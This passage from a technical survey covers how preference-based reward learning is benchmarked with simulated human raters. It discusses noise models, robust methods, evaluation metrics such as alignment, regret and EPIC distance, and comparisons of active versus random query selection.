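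A rater's reliability can also vary by subject. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulates this by making β depend on the query. Each of its four teachers has an area of expertise where β is close to 1, and β falls towards zero outside it. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that would make β fall.) Some questions compare segments from two different areas, and no teacher can answer those well.

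Sending each question to the teacher with the highest β, instead of a random one, raised PEBBLE's average final reward from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 on the two-legged walking task. The pole-balancing result varied a great deal between the five runs. The program also had access to every teacher's β, which would not be available with people, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what we should expect with human teachers.

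### How well robust methods cope

Most methods for handling wrong answers are designed for answers flipped at a constant rate, as in the Mistake teacher. Information theory limits how much these methods can learn from each answer. An answer from an otherwise perfect teacher provides at most 0.53 bits at a flip rate of 10%, 0.12 bits at 30% and 0.03 bits at 40%, so it takes at least 2, 8 or 34 answers, respectively, to match the information in one perfect answer. At 50%, answers carry no information, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that every method it tested on Quadruped tasks got worse as the flip rate approached that level.

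*RIME*, by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), is a standard point of comparison. It checks each answer against the reward model's current prediction, ignoring answers whose predicted probability falls below a cutoff that changes during training and reversing any below one in 1,000. With 1,000 answers and 30% of them flipped, *RIME* scored 741 on the two-legged walking task and PEBBLE scored 431. A robot trained on an oracle's answers can approach 1,000. With only 500 answers, *RIME* scored 493. Much of its robustness therefore came from the extra data.

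Later methods reportedly work at higher flip rates. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes a method that equalled or beat its competitors on datasets with up to 40% wrong labels. The method rewards behaviour for resembling what people preferred, without using the logistic rule. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models, each on answers that the others classify as clean. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), it also handles 40% flips, but it needs demonstrations as well as comparisons. Answers contain little information at that flip rate, so the demonstrations probably contribute a lot.

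Li and colleagues tested whether this robustness extends to errors that depend on what the segments show. They ran *RIME* on three simulated walking and running tasks with 10% to 40% wrong answers. In some tests the errors fell on similar-looking segments, and in others on segments with different amounts of force at the joints. "Margin" errors fell on the pairs whose rewards were closest according to the learner's reward model.

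At an overall error rate of 10%, these patterned errors did more harm than uniform flips in 83% of comparisons. With 40% errors on the running task, *RIME* scored 309 under uniform flips and 2 under margin errors, but on the two-legged walking task, margin errors did less harm than uniform flips at rates up to 30%. *RIME*'s filter often did not help. On the running task, at least one of three methods without a filter beat *RIME* in 94% of settings. On the walking task with 30% uniform flips, *RIME* scored 363, half of what Cheng and colleagues had reported with the same number of answers. The two papers' results on Quadruped were close.

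Margin errors are an extreme test. People may well err on pairs that are truly close, but they cannot know which pairs the learner scores as close, and early in training these can include pairs with a large true gap. The simulated teacher also gets every selected pair wrong, whereas a person who could not tell the segments apart would get about half right.

Errors on similar segments can also be much less harmful than uniform flips. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, as the teacher for a pole-balancing task. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on images that looked alike. An agent trained on its answers scored −201, while one trained with uniform flips at the same rate scored −2,237.

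## Running a benchmark: drawing the users and scoring what was learned

A benchmark repeats the learning loop for many simulated users and measures how close the program has come to each hidden reward. A typical test goes as follows:

1. Draw the hidden rewards, one for each simulated user.
2. Fix a pool of trajectories from which every method must build its queries, and set aside others for testing.
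3. Choose the simulator, including its β or error rates, and the learner's likelihood.
4. Set the query budget, usually a few dozen questions.
5. Run every method on the same users with the same pool and random seeds. Include a version that picks its queries at random.
6. Score the learned reward after each answer.
7. For each user, subtract one method's score from another's, and test whether the differences are reliably above or below zero.

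Random selection is in the list because a new method often changes the learner as well as how questions are chosen. Zhou and Biyik compared five learners on 12 tasks, with a budget of 60 queries and 12 seeds, and ran each learner with both active and random queries. Their own learner matched or beat the other four even when it asked random questions, so some of its lead did not come from active learning, which a comparison of only the active versions would not have shown.

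Step 7 matters because some users are much easier to learn than others. Suppose five users produce these scores:

| User | Active | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

The average difference is 0.042. A test that treats the two columns as separate groups does not detect a difference, because the users vary so much that the standard error is 0.065. A paired test uses only the last column, where the standard error is 0.006.

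The usual paired test is the t-test, which assumes roughly normal differences. Because their scores were bounded and far from normal, Tung and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with the ranks of the differences. The Wilcoxon test needs more users than the t-test, because with only five its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.06, even if all five differences have the same sign.

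A researcher can easily simulate enough users to make any real difference statistically significant, so it is more useful to ask whether the difference is large enough to matter. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether their method was at most 0.03 worse than its rivals, a margin they considered too small for a user to notice. They concluded that it was within this margin in all four of their robot tasks. That is hard to reconcile with their averages for the task of choosing a robot's voice, where their method's alignment was 0.80 and the best rival's was 0.85.

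### Drawing the hidden rewards

Most benchmarks use linear rewards with random weights. Ellis and colleagues drew 50 weight vectors for a synthetic task with 15 features. Dennler and colleagues drew 100 users at each of four feature counts, from 4 to 32, and asked each user to rank four trajectories 30 times. They drew the weight vectors from a ball of radius one, so some are shorter than others. With β fixed, a user with a shorter vector gives noisier answers. If the draw is uniform, about one user in 16 has a weight vector shorter than half the maximum length when there are four features, and practically none do when there are 32. The number of features therefore changes how noisy the users are as well as how hard the learning problem is.

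Random weights cover many preferences, including some that no real person has. If the weights for the cup-carrying robot were drawn uniformly, half the simulated users would prefer it to pass close to the furniture. A method that assumes people want the robot to avoid obstacles would gain nothing from that assumption with these users.

A weighted sum of speed and closeness cannot describe someone who likes a medium speed, because it treats more speed as always better or always worse. Quadratic rewards can describe this preference, which is one reason Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues included them in their tests of Gaussian processes. Ellis and colleagues used another nonlinear reward for a simulated arm that feeds a patient. The reward was the negative distance between the spoon and a hidden goal position, which the learner had to find.

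The third option is to use the reward that comes with a simulated environment, such as the points a walking robot earns for moving forward. Zhou and Biyik did this for walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. These rewards describe sensible behaviour and suit neural networks, but each task has only one user. Running a task with 12 seeds shows how much the results depend on chance, but not how they would change for users who want something else.

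### The pool and the noise

A logistic user's error rate depends on the spread of rewards in the trajectory pool as well as on β, so the choice of pool affects the noise. If every trajectory comes from a robot acting at random, the rewards may all be close together, and adding some expert trajectories will make the same user more reliable.

The number of features can have this effect too. Suppose the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of one across the pool. If the weight vector has length one, the rewards also have a standard deviation of one, however many features there are. But if the researcher draws each weight between −1 and 1 and does not rescale the vector, the rewards' standard deviation is typically 1 with three features and 2 with twelve. A logistic user with β = 1 then gets about 27% of random pairs wrong with three features and 17% with twelve. A chart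 of performance against the number of features would reflect both the harder learning problem and the user's more accurate answers.

Rescaling the rewards has the largest effect. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) multiplies the hidden rewards by 100 in a simulation with ten users. Before rescaling, the gap between the best and second-best options could be as small as 0.01, at which a logistic user with β = 1 chooses almost at random. Afterwards, the smallest gap was 1.00 and the median was 2.22, at which the same user chooses the better option 73% and 90% of the time, respectively. Many papers report only β, but this one's appendix also lists the scaling and the resulting gaps, so readers can work out the noise.

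### The user and the user model in APReL

*APReL*, the software library for these methods, keeps the user who answers and the user the learner assumes in separate objects. APReL's *Example*, a page of the library's documentation, teaches a program what someone wants in Mountain Car, the valley-climbing task. The code has the following parts:

- The environment comes with a function that computes three features of each trajectory: the car's lowest position, its highest position and its average speed. The function subtracts the mean of each feature and divides by its standard deviation.
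- The pool contains ten random trajectories, which make 45 possible pairs.
- An object called `true_user` answers the queries. In the example it shows the trajectories to a real person and waits for a reply.
- An object called `user_model` is the learner's likelihood, here a softmax rule. The belief and the acquisition function use this object and never look inside `true_user`.
- A loop runs ten times. Each time, it finds the query with the highest information gain, passes it to `true_user` and updates the belief.

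A researcher can turn this into a simulated test by replacing the person with a second softmax user that has its own hidden weights. Giving both users the same β creates a matched test. Changing β in only one, or replacing `true_user` with a different response rule, tests what happens when the learner's model of human responses is wrong.

The separation also prevents a simple programming mistake. If one object did both jobs, changing the simulated user's noise would silently change the learner's assumption too, so the test could never reveal a mismatch between them.

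### Scoring the weights and scoring the behaviour

Suppose the program in the cup example has learned the weights (0.8, −0.6), where the truth is (0.6, −0.8). The robot also gains a fourth trajectory, D, with speed 2.6 and closeness 1.0. (It replaces the D that served to explain logistic users.)

| Trajectory | Speed | Closeness | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
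| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| D | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.48 |

Alignment compares the weights. It is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true vectors,

alignment = (w · w*) / (|w| |w*|),

and runs from −1 for opposite weights to 1 for weights that point the same way. Both vectors here have length one, so the alignment is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

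Relative reward compares the program's choice of behaviour with the user's. The program would choose D, because D has the highest learned reward, but the user would have chosen A. The relative reward is the true reward of D divided by that of A, which is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95.

That ratio depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. If we add 10 to every reward, it becomes 10.76 / 10.80 = 0.996. If we subtract 0.7 instead, it becomes 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. The program picks D in all three cases, and the user loses the same 0.04 in reward. A score of 99% may therefore mean that the robot has learned well, or only that every trajectory in the pool has a large positive reward.

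Regret, the difference between the two rewards, is 0.04 whichever constant we add, but it depends on the units. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes it 4. To remove the effect of both the constant and the units, we can rescale the rewards so that the worst trajectory in the pool scores 0 and the best scores 1, which gives D a score of 1.26 / 1.30 = 0.97. But this score depends on how bad the worst trajectory is, so adding one with a reward of −10 would raise D's score to 0.996.

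Researchers also have to decide whether to score the program's best guess or its whole belief. Suppose the belief is split equally between (0.8, −0.6) and (0.352, −0.936), which lies equally far from the truth on the other side. The average of the two vectors points in the right direction, so its alignment is 1, but the average of their alignments is 0.96. Dennler and colleagues define alignment as an average over the belief but compute regret from a single estimate. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) averages regret over the belief as well. In the split example, this gives 0.02, because D is the best choice under one candidate and A under the other. The best guess has zero regret. Averaging therefore penalizes a program for being unsure, even if it would already act correctly.

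Researchers also have to choose when to measure. Dennler and colleagues averaged each score over all 30 rounds, which favours methods that learn early. This average can hide cases where one method leads after five answers and another after thirty, so it works best alongside the full learning curve.

### How badly these measures can mislead

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, concluded that neither kind of measure reliably shows how well a robot has adapted to its user. They proved that unless alignment is exactly 1, there is no limit to how much reward the robot can lose.

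The cup example shows how this can happen. Increasing any trajectory's speed and closeness by the same amount, k, lowers its reward by 0.2k under the true weights but raises it by 0.2k under the learned weights. If the robot can choose between A and a trajectory that is 100 units higher on both features, it will pick the second and lose 20 units of true reward, even though its alignment is still 0.96. Whenever the two weight vectors point in different directions, some change in the features will lower the true reward while raising the learned one.

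The argument holds only if trajectories can differ without limit. Real features have a range, so the loss is bounded. If the true weights have length one, the loss is at most the sine of the angle between the true and learned weights, times the distance between the features of the chosen trajectory and those of the best one. The sine is 0.28 at an alignment of 0.96 and still 0.14 at 0.99, so the bound is small only when alignment is very high. In the example, alignment is 0.96 and A and D are 0.78 apart, so the loss could have been as large as 0.22. The actual loss of 0.04 was fairly lucky.

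Wilde and Alonso-Mora's second result is that a high relative reward in the training task does not guarantee a high one in a new task, where it can be arbitrarily close to zero. With only A, B and C available, A scores highest under the weights (0.8, −0.6), which gives a perfect relative reward of 1. In a new room where the choice is between A and a trajectory with speed 6 and closeness 4.5, the second trajectory scores higher under the same weights, but its true reward is 0.

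They also give a less extreme example. A robot drives along curved paths, and its user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with weights (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98.

| Estimate | Alignment | Regret, first destination | Regret, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

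Alignment cannot separate the two estimates, and regret ranks them in opposite orders at the two destinations. (The paper prints the second estimate's relative reward at the second destination as 0.1, but with no regret it must be 1.)

To see how common such cases are, Wilde and Alonso-Mora generated random users for the curved paths, a driving simulator and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew sets of 100 random weight vectors, picked some from each set as users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.41 to 0.45, and for some users it was negative. In one path-planning case, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the available reward, on a scale normalized for that case. In others, almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal. The correlation between relative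 reward in training and in testing was 0.44 for the paths, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.

No learner produced the estimates behind these figures. Real learners tend to make structured errors, such as leaving a weight uncertain because it hardly affects any query, so the correlations in an actual benchmark could be higher or lower. The figures also describe single users in single tasks, whereas benchmarks report averages over many users and tasks. Averaging may hide the problem more than it solves it, because a method that does well on average can still fail badly for particular users.

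In the Mountain Car example from *APReL*, alignment would have understated how useful the learned weights were. The person who answered the ten queries wanted the car to get as far as possible, which corresponds to weights of (0, 1, 0). The program learned (−0.28, 0.73, 0.62), an alignment of only 0.73. But a car has to back up and gain speed before it can get far. The learned weights reward both of these as well as distance, and a car trained on them reached the flag. The same weights might have worked badly in a landscape where speed did not help.

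Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest measuring reward in several test tasks, perhaps including tasks chosen to expose errors. This is why step 2 includes a separate test pool.

### Predicting held-out answers

Neural networks need other measures, because two networks with completely different weights can represent the same reward. One option is to ask the simulated user some extra questions, withhold the answers from the learner, and check how well it predicts them. The held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the learned model gives to each of the user's answers. Higher is better, and guessing 50% every time scores −0.69.

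Suppose a logistic user with β = 5 answers questions about all six pairs of the trajectories A, B, C and D many times. The expected scores are:

| Learned weights | β assumed by the learner | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8), the truth | 5 | −0.21 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 5 | −0.25 |
| (0.6, −0.8), the truth | 1 | −0.43 |

The program with the correct weights and the wrong β scores worst on log-likelihood, although it would always choose the right trajectory. Log-likelihood depends on how accurately the program estimates both the user's preferences and their reliability. That is useful if the program has to choose more questions, but log-likelihood is a weak indicator of how the robot will act.

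Even with perfect knowledge, the score here is only −0.21, because nobody can predict the user's random errors. This maximum depends on the user's noise and on the test questions, so a score of −0.3 might be excellent in one benchmark and mediocre in another. For example, adding easy pairs to the test set would raise every method's score.

Prediction accuracy measures how often the learned reward ranks a pair correctly, ignoring the probabilities. The weights (0.8, −0.6) rank five of the six pairs correctly. Their only mistake is to rank D above A, which is the one mistake that changes what the robot does. If they had swapped B and C instead, the accuracy would be the same, but the robot would behave perfectly.

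*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses a related score based on rankings, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Without ties, it is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs, which is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67 in the example. Despite its name, it does not measure the angle between weight vectors. Like log-likelihood and accuracy, it requires only a user's preferences, not a hidden reward, so researchers can also use it with real people.

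### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a simulated test, the true reward is available, so a researcher can also compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC distance to do this for rewards that score single steps of behaviour. Simply comparing the reward values would be misleading, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a bonus for every step towards a goal and an equal penalty for every step away cancel out over a round trip. If later rewards are suitably discounted, adding this bonus and penalty never changes which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. Researchers call such additions potential shaping.

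EPIC first adjusts each reward function by averages over possible states and actions, in a way that cancels any shaping. It then computes the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 between two rewards that differ only in scale or shaping, 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards and 1 between exact opposites. The cup example has no individual steps, but Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler version that applies the same formula to whole trajectories. The true and learned rewards of A, B, C and D have a correlation of 0.987, so their distance is 0.08.

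Unlike alignment, EPIC comes with a limit on regret. If γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose weight, the regret of the best policy under the learned reward is at most

16K × |R| × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

Here |R| is the typical size of the true reward (its root mean square over the collection of steps), and K, which is at least 1, is larger when the collection under-represents steps that the policies take. The limit holds even in environments the learner has never seen, provided the collection includes the steps that matter there. But it is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed 2 / (1 − γ), so the limit is uninformative unless the distance is below one eighth.

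But a large distance does not necessarily produce bad behaviour. If the robot's actions had no effect on what happened next, every policy would earn the same no matter how wrong the learned reward was.

The EPIC distance also depends on which steps are used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on steps from a robot moving at random and practically zero on steps from an expert, because neither visits the spot. When the steps came from a mixture of the two, some of the robots wandered into the spot and the distance rose to 0.40. A robot trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

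### Counting the cost of learning

All of these measures ignore what the user goes through while the program learns. Cumulative regret, the quantity that dueling-bandit algorithms try to keep low, does count this cost:

cumulative regret = the sum, over rounds 1 to T, of (best available reward − reward of what the program showed or did).

If the cup robot carries out both trajectories in each query, asking about A and B loses 0.6 in reward, because B is worse than A by that amount. Asking about B and C loses 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.9. The second question can still be better because it provides information about obstacles and the first does not. Showing A twice loses no reward but provides no information.

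Cumulative regret is the natural score when users experience the options themselves, as when an exoskeleton tests different gaits on its wearer. It makes less sense when users watch short videos before the robot starts work, since a bad trajectory on a screen does no harm. A method designed to learn weights quickly can score poorly on cumulative regret because it works as intended.

Total regret also does not show whether the program has finished learning. A regret of 50 after 500 rounds could mean a steady loss of 0.1 per round, or 50 early mistakes that each added 1, with none since. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), which simulates 50 users of a software assistant for 500 rounds, therefore also reports final accuracy on held-out requests. Repeating such long tests takes a lot of computation, and some researchers run each setting only once. *Personalized Alignment Revisited*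 did so and describes its regret curves as a qualitative sanity check.

### Training a robot on the learned reward

For many readers, the most convincing test is to train a robot on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns. To compare tasks, researchers normalize this return. A common version is

normalized return = (return with the learned reward − return of a random policy) / (return with the true reward − return of a random policy).

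If a random policy earns 100, a policy trained on the true reward earns 900, and one trained on the learned reward earns 740, the score is 0.8.

The score in this test depends on both the quality of the reward and the success of the training. In a second version of Gleave and colleagues' maze, with the wall in a different place, robots trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.0, while robots trained on the true reward scored −6.6. The learned reward cannot have been more accurate than the true one, so perhaps it was easier to learn from, or the training runs were lucky.

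A robot can also earn a good return when the learned preferences are wrong. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned the order A, C, B. A robot following the learned order goes to A and earns the highest possible return. If the way to A is later blocked, the robot will go to C, which the user likes least.

Methods that differ on other measures can still produce policies with similar returns. Zhou and Biyik used a fixed set of recorded behaviour to train policies on the rewards from each of their five active learners. The learners had differed in log-likelihood, but the policies performed about equally well, and close to policies trained on the true reward. This is possibly because training from recordings keeps a policy near the recorded behaviour, which limits the harm an inaccurate reward can do.

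In many benchmarks, the robot learns to act while the program is still learning the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward could train a new robot from scratch. They froze the learned reward, used it to train a new policy, and measured the true reward that policy earned.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A logistic user with β = 1 compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments. They kept the number of questions fixed and varied how long the original robot trained between rounds of questions, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. At each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new robots on each. When the original robots trained longer, they did better, but the new robots did worse.

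McKinney and colleagues think the reason is that a well-trained robot mostly produces good segments, so the user compares good behaviour with good behaviour. The reward is then learned from few examples of bad behaviour, which is how an untrained robot behaves at first. Segments from the longest runs did cluster at high rewards, but the experiment did not isolate this as the cause.

A second test used a simulated building with an inner and an outer room, where the robot earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original robots rarely saw the outer room, and some reward networks wrongly assigned high values to places there. New robots headed for those places, and some earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, these errors shrank and every new robot did at least as well as the original. The original robots performed about the same with or without averaging,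 so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

The test and EPIC do not always agree. In a small grid world, longer training increased the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards but did not make new robots perform worse.

McKinney and colleagues chose their queries at random, and active selection could reduce the problem or make it worse. Methods such as Thompson sampling, which show the trajectories that look best so far, might concentrate the data on good behaviour, as a well-trained robot does. Methods that select queries by uncertainty might cover the neglected regions, if the pool includes them.

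Some learned rewards pass this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct a flawed, hand-written reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. In the blood-sugar task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. A benchmark that uses retraining should therefore report how long the new policy trained, and preferably its return at several points during training.

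### Choosing questions to suit the measure

The best questions depend on which measure the researcher cares about, and Ellis and colleagues built the measure into the acquisition function. Information gain favors questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights, even uncertainty that makes no difference. For instance, the weights (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) rank A, B and C identically, so a question that separates the two vectors is wasted if the robot will only ever use those three.

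Their method starts with a function f that says how similar two rewards are for the purpose at hand. For each possible query, it then does the following:

1. It works out how each answer would change the belief.
2. It draws pairs of reward functions from the changed belief and averages their similarity under f.
3. It weights these averages by the probability of each answer.

The method selects the query with the highest result. Because the true reward is unknown, it uses agreement among the remaining candidates as a substitute. If all of them would lead to the same behaviour, further queries are of no use to the method, even if the candidates' weights differ. With a particular choice of f, the method reduces to information gain.

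Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. One was based on log-likelihood and one on EPIC distance. The third compared the probabilities with which a softmax user would choose each trajectory from a fixed set. They tested the learned rewards in a different setting from the one where the program asked its questions. In the synthetic task with 15 features, ten had a different distribution in the test. In the feeding task, the program asked about one model of robot arm and the test used another.

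The synthetic task, where EPIC does not apply, went as predicted. The log-likelihood version scored best on log-likelihood, the softmax version scored best on the softmax measure, and both beat information gain on both measures. In the feeding task, all three versions beat information gain on all three measures. Part of this advantage arose because f can take into account the setting where the robot will work, which ordinary information gain does not.

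In their third task, the program learned to judge writing from comments in an online forum about pets' health and then had to judge comments in a philosophy forum. The log-likelihood version also did better on the softmax measure, although the softmax version had been ahead after the first few questions. The researchers suggest that looking only one question ahead may have hurt the softmax version later on.

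A benchmark with a single score can thus favour a method designed around that score. Reporting a second measure that none of the methods optimizes, such as regret in unseen tasks, would make it easier to tell whether a method scores well because it learns better or because it was designed for the first measure.

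## What simulated tests have found about choosing questions

Active selection beats random selection in many simulated tests, but the advantage ranges from large to none. Its size depends largely on how the simulated user makes mistakes and on how well the learner's uncertainty reflects what it has yet to learn.

### How much one answer can tell the learner

Suppose a query has two options. Let p_w be the probability that a user with weights w picks the first one, and let p̄ be the average of p_w over the learner's belief. The uncertainty of a two-way answer with probability p, in bits, is

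H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Then

information gain = H(p̄) − (average of H(p_w) over the belief).

For example, a learner might have two equally likely hypotheses about the user, that the first option is better by 2 or that it is worse by 2. A logistic user with β = 1 picks the first option with probability 0.881 under the first hypothesis and 0.119 under the second. These average to 0.5, so the learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis, the user's answer still has 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.47 bits. An oracle's answer is certain under each hypothesis, so the same query gives the full 1 bit.

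With a continuous belief, the learner draws M weight vectors and uses them to estimate the averages. Bıyık and colleagues write the estimate as

(1/M) × sum over vectors and answers of P(answer | w) × log₂[P(answer | w) / P̄(answer)],

where P̄ is the average probability of that answer over the M vectors. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The table gives the information gain for several gap sizes and four kinds of user. The last kind picks the better option nine times in ten, whatever the gap.

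| Gap under the two hypotheses | Oracle | Logistic, β = 5 | Logistic, β = 1 | One slip in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (identical options) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| +2 and −2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| +4 and −4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

With the oracle or the user who slips, every query that separates the hypotheses is equally good, however small the difference in reward between its options. The size of that difference matters a great deal with logistic users, so methods that find easy questions gain an advantage in tests with logistic noise that they don't get with an oracle.

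The learner calculates these scores from its own likelihood, which may not match the user. If it assumes an oracle but the user is logistic with β = 1, it gives the second row and the last the same score. It may then ask about a gap of 0.1 and treat the answer as certain, although the user gets such questions wrong 47.5% of the time. Conversely, a learner that assumes β = 1 will avoid the query with a gap of 0.1 even if the user is an oracle. If it does ask, the oracle's correct answer shifts its odds by a factor of only 1.1.

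Selection also helps more when the available queries differ more in how much information they provide. In the earlier example with four candidate weight vectors, the learner had three possible queries after the first answer. One was worth 0.53 bits and the other two 0.21 bits each, so a random choice would have gained 0.32 bits on average. If all three had been worth the same, selection would have had no advantage over a random choice.

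### Information gain against volume removal

The information gain method comes from *Asking Easy Questions*, where Bıyık and colleagues compared it with volume removal, which can favour identical options. They used four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They drew 100 hidden weight vectors of length one and let each method choose from 500,000 random queries. In all four tasks, alignment rose faster with information gain, with or without an "About Equal" answer. In three of the tasks, they also had each method construct its own queries instead of choosing from a list, and information gain again performed better.

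The researchers scaled each feature to unit variance and simulated noisy users using a logistic rule with β = 1. If the features were independent, such a user would answer roughly a quarter of random questions wrong, so selecting easy questions could help a lot.

The learning curves compare information gain only with volume removal. Random selection appears in the counts of wrong answers, where information gain did slightly better. The study is good evidence that information gain is the better of the two active methods, but it doesn't show how much faster information gain learns than random selection.

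Two further tests concerned the "About Equal" answer, which could help because it replaces wrong choices or because a tie is itself informative. When the researchers discarded the ties, learning slowed in three of the tasks and hardly changed in the linear system, so the ties did provide useful information. The researchers also simulated users whose threshold for noticing a difference varied between 0 and 2 and was unknown to the learner. Offering "About Equal" still helped, though less than when the learner knew the threshold.

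The same paper has a rule for when to stop asking. Each query has a penalty, in bits, which might represent the user's time. The program subtracts the penalty from the query's information gain and stops when even the best query scores below zero. The researchers set the penalty with 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. It stopped close to the best point.

They also present a proof that the rule is optimal, but it covers only programs that fix their later questions before the first answer arrives. A program that adapts its questions to the answers can do better. Suppose a user cares about either speed or distance and wants either more or less of it, with all four cases equally likely. The user never errs, and picks the default setting when asked about the feature they don't care about.

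- Asking which feature matters yields 1 bit. If it costs 1.05, it scores −0.05.
- Asking whether the user would prefer a higher speed to the default yields 0.81 bits, because the answer is yes in only one of the four cases. If it costs 0.85, it scores −0.04. The same goes for a lower speed, and for more or less distance.

The rule stops immediately. But a program that first asks which feature matters, and then whether the user would prefer more of it to the default, gains 2 bits of information at a cost of 1.90. The rule is therefore better understood as a sensible heuristic.

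### Five learners on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik provide the most detailed recent comparison of active and random questions. As described earlier, they gave five learners 60 queries on each of 12 tasks and repeated every run with 12 seeds. The tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot behaviour. All five learners use a small neural network as the reward function, and differ in how they represent their uncertainty about it:

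- The deep ensemble trains five networks separately and compares their predictions.
- Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it to produce 100 variants.
- The Laplace method trains one network, then fits a bell-shaped distribution around the result.
- Last-layer MCMC trains one network, then explores plausible values for its final layer with a random walk.
- PreferenceEKF, the researchers' own method, restricts the network's weights to 200 directions of variation. It keeps a bell-shaped belief over these and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects.

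Every learner started with eight answered queries, then chose more from a pool of 150,000. Each run's score was the area under its learning curve, which tracked log-likelihood on 3,000 held-out queries. The table shows how much choosing queries by information gain, rather than at random, raised that score.

| Learner | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
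| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Three of the five learners clearly benefited from active selection, but the test found no reliable gain for the other two. The main text fairly describes active selection as matching or beating random selection for all five. An appendix states that all five active versions beat random selection, which these figures don't support.

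The choice of learner often mattered more than the choice of questions. With active selection, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the deep ensemble and 0.25 higher than dropout. Active selection improved PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01, perhaps because it tended to start with a higher score than the others and had less room to improve.

Dropout's poor predictions can explain its result. In a separate test of how the methods scale, its final log-likelihood ranged from −0.61 to −0.82, while guessing scores −0.69. A learner that predicts about as well as guessing has no useful uncertainty for choosing questions. The deep ensemble improved from −0.52 with five networks to −0.31 with 100, so the usual five may be too few. Each of these figures is based on three seeds.

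Active selection also takes more computing time. It raised the running time of last-layer MCMC from 572 to 780 minutes, and that of PreferenceEKF from ten minutes to about twelve.

### Other ways of scoring a question

Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with two other acquisition functions, disagreement and entropy. Disagreement, as they define it, picks the query on which the sampled networks' predictions of the winner differ most. Entropy picks the query whose answer the learner predicts with the least certainty. With either function, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC did no better than with random questions. Information gain was the only function with which active selection matched or beat random selection for all five learners. Disagreement came second overall and entropy third.

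The formula suggests why. Entropy is only the first term of information gain, so it gives identical options the highest possible score. Disagreement about the winner avoids exactly identical options, but it does not account for how confident each network is, so it treats a gap of 0.1 like a gap of 4. Both functions can therefore lead the learner to ask questions that a logistic user answers almost at random.

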